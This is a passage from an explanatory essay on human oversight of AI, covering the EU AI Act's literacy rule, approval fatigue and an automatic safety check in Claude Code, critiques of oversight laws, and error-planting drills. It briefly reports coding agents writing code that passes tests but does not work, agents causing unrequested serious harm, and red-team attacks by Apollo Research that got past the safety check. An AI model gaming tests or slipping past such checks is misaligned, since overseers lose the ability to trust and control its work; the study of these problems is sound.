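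The AI Act also has a rule on AI literacy, Article 4, which legislators weakened in 2026. It had required organizations to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. The new wording, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, requires them to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the stricter duty did not suit every organization and burdened small ones in particular.

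An employer could probably meet the duty by offering a suitable course, whether or not its staff then caught more errors. The experiments on AI lessons give little reason to assume they would. The duty also covers only staff and others who use AI on an organization's behalf, so it doesn't help someone who asks a chatbot about their symptoms at home.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

An AI agent carries out tasks itself, for example by running commands on a computer. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users by default to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

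Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of requests if 99% were safe. Better evidence comes from a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. In each session, the text of one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6%) of the testers refused it.

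Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue therefore made things worse, but testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early on. They had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful.

Anthropic gave the same commands to an automatic check, which blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused only 6 that the check had allowed. Using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so human approval would have added almost nothing. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, but the gap is too large for modest flaws in the test to explain. The comparison omits the share of safe commands that the check blocks by mistake, which matters because a check that blocked everything would catch every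 dangerous command but be useless.

Many users had already stopped reviewing commands. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run almost any command without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals turned off. In August, Anthropic began making the automatic check the default for new sessions on several plans.

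Data from real use also favor the automatic check, but less clearly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found that 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. An AI model graded the harm. Anthropic did not randomly assign users to a method, so differences between users or their tasks may explain part of the gap.

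Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, compared with 3% of its requests to approve single actions. Users see a plan before the work starts and can compare it with what they want, which they know better than the agent does. Some of these rejections must reflect changes of mind or matters of taste, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors, but it does show that they don't approve everything out of habit.

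Experienced programmers also try to prevent errors before an agent starts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits in advance, planned tasks with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. But they had trouble reviewing the agents' code, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. That is risky because agents sometimes write code that passes its tests but doesn't work.

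Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Reviewers may pay more attention when they have only a few important requests to review, but Anthropic's test did not measure that.

### Do oversight rules legitimize flawed systems?

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. He examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents on government algorithms. Of these, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasized human discretion and 7 called for "meaningful" human input.

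He starts from evidence that people often follow an algorithm's bad advice and reject its good advice. He argues that a rule putting a person in charge still reassures the public and policymakers. An agency can then adopt a system it would otherwise have had to improve or abandon, and blame the operator when something goes wrong.

In Green's clearest example, Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the technology blamed the investigators, yet the chief acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators should have been more thorough, but thinks the people who chose and sold such a system bear more of the responsibility.

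He proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that it improves decisions and that people can oversee it effectively. They could adopt it only after public review and approval.

Defenders of human oversight reply that it can work under the right conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four: overseers need the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own attention and actions, and the intention to prevent harm. An overseer with a broken stop button lacks the power to change what happens, and even a skeptical overseer lacks control over their attention if the job is so dull that their mind can't help wandering.

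The best field evidence for this reply comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, with help from a program that scores each family's risk from 1 to 20. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a period when a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

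These workers had their own information, including what the caller had told them and the family's records. The fault was discovered only some time after the program went into use, so many of them probably resisted wrong scores without knowing that the program was faulty. Knowing more about each case seems to have helped them more than knowing about the fault. However, the study covers only one county, and many of the scores were only slightly wrong. Staff also had to consider more than the score, so the results don't show how many errors they recognized.

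Green cites this study but thinks most of the evidence points the other way. He also argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. That is plausible for a prediction about whether someone will commit a crime, but not for a legal citation, which anyone can look up. His argument is therefore strongest where overseers have nothing independent to check the algorithm's output against.

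Both sides could accept a rule that organizations must measure whether their overseers catch errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, proposes comparing the time reviewers have with the time they need, and recording how many planted faults they catch. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that employers who measure workers' output must not penalize them for overruling the system.

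Lack of time alone can make oversight impossible. Suppose an official has to approve 200 decisions in an eight-hour day, and a proper review takes 6 minutes. The official has time to properly review only 80 of them, even if they distrust every one.

Counting how often people overrule an AI is a poor substitute for measuring errors. Someone who never overrules a system with known errors is missing some, but pressure to overrule it more often could make decisions worse. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes that good oversight also has to limit the harm people cause by intervening wrongly.

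### When a few skeptics are enough

The strongest argument for public awareness is that a few skeptical people may find an error, publicize it and press a company, court or regulator to fix it for everyone, even if most users never check anything.

Suppose a chatbot gives the same wrong answer about a medicine to 10,000 people a month, and 1% of them check it. Checking protects 100 people a month, and doubling the share who check would protect another 100. But if one person who checks reports the error and the company fixes it, the fix protects all 10,000 people every month from then on.

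This has already happened with software. Scientists who documented Excel's errors with gene names helped get genes renamed, which protects colleagues who have never heard of the problem. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a larger example involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot. The driver in the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, had been watching a movie and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

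The US road safety regulator later examined nearly a thousand crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part, and concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles for a software update that made alerts more prominent and let the car suspend automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

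Drivers did not have to follow the news to receive the update. However, Kahn and colleagues say that it was unclear how well the changes worked and that drivers could ignore some of them. The regulator opened a new investigation in April 2024. More prominent alerts still depend on the driver's attention, whereas suspending inattentive drivers does not.

Pressure from skeptical users works only if someone with power takes them seriously. In Britain, the Post Office's faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Kahn and colleagues describe how people accepted the software's figures despite substantial evidence that they were wrong, preferring to believe that hundreds of branch managers were thieves.

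It also works best when an error repeats in the same form, as Excel's gene errors did. A chatbot may invent a different court case for each lawyer, so reporting one doesn't prevent the next. Publicity can still push companies to make their models invent less or add automatic checks, but both are harder than correcting a single known error. Skeptics may also ask for the wrong remedy if they can't tell whether a model made a mistake or was instructed to mislead them.

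### Safeguards that need less doubt

Automatic checks don't require anyone to suspect a particular answer. Software can look up every citation in a legal brief, and the AI agent that Liu and colleagues tested caught all of the non-existent cases they had planted. But checking that a case exists won't reveal a false description of it, and users may wrongly assume that everything the software didn't flag is correct, as strong writers did with Word's spelling and grammar checker.

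Automatic checks also make errors. Anthropic's check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in its test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tried to get past the check with artificial attacks, and the check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. Each check uses a little extra computing, and a wrongly blocked command delays the user. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, though some of those blocks were presumably correct.

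Another approach is to make people answer a question before they see the AI's answer. Researchers call designs like this cognitive forcing. Green considers them promising and cites experiments in which they improved the decisions people made with an algorithm's help. In one of these experiments, by Buçinca and colleagues, forcing designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and a company competing for users has little reason to adopt a feature they dislike.

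Answering first is not enough by itself, since Bo, Wan and Anderson's participants did so and still often gave in to wrong advice. It also takes time, because people have to do the task themselves as well as consider the AI's answer. This may be worthwhile for a radiologist, who can read a scan without help, but not for someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule because they don't know the answer.

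Organizations could also test people by planting errors. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues propose such a test for doctors who use AI to draft emails to patients. The organization would first choose which kinds of error to test and assess the risks. It would then insert medically false statements into a few drafts and block those emails from going out. Doctors who missed the errors would get extra training, and the organization would watch for harm from the drill.

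Hunter and colleagues have not measured whether such drills work. The closest evidence comes from the spacecraft simulation, in which students who had seen one wrong diagnosis were less likely to accept a later one. But the students became more careful mainly about the kind of failure they had seen, so a drill about wrong doses might not help doctors notice a missing allergy warning. Drills also take staff time and could do harm if a planted error reached a patient.

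An article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the AI Act should require tests of human oversight, because oversight sometimes works and often fails. Drills with planted errors would provide such a test. A single drill reveals little about one person, because a doctor who normally catches 80% of planted errors would still fail one drill in five. But a hospital that ran 100 drills with different doctors would learn its overall catch rate to within about 8 percentage points, and could then decide whether its doctors' review was a good enough safeguard.
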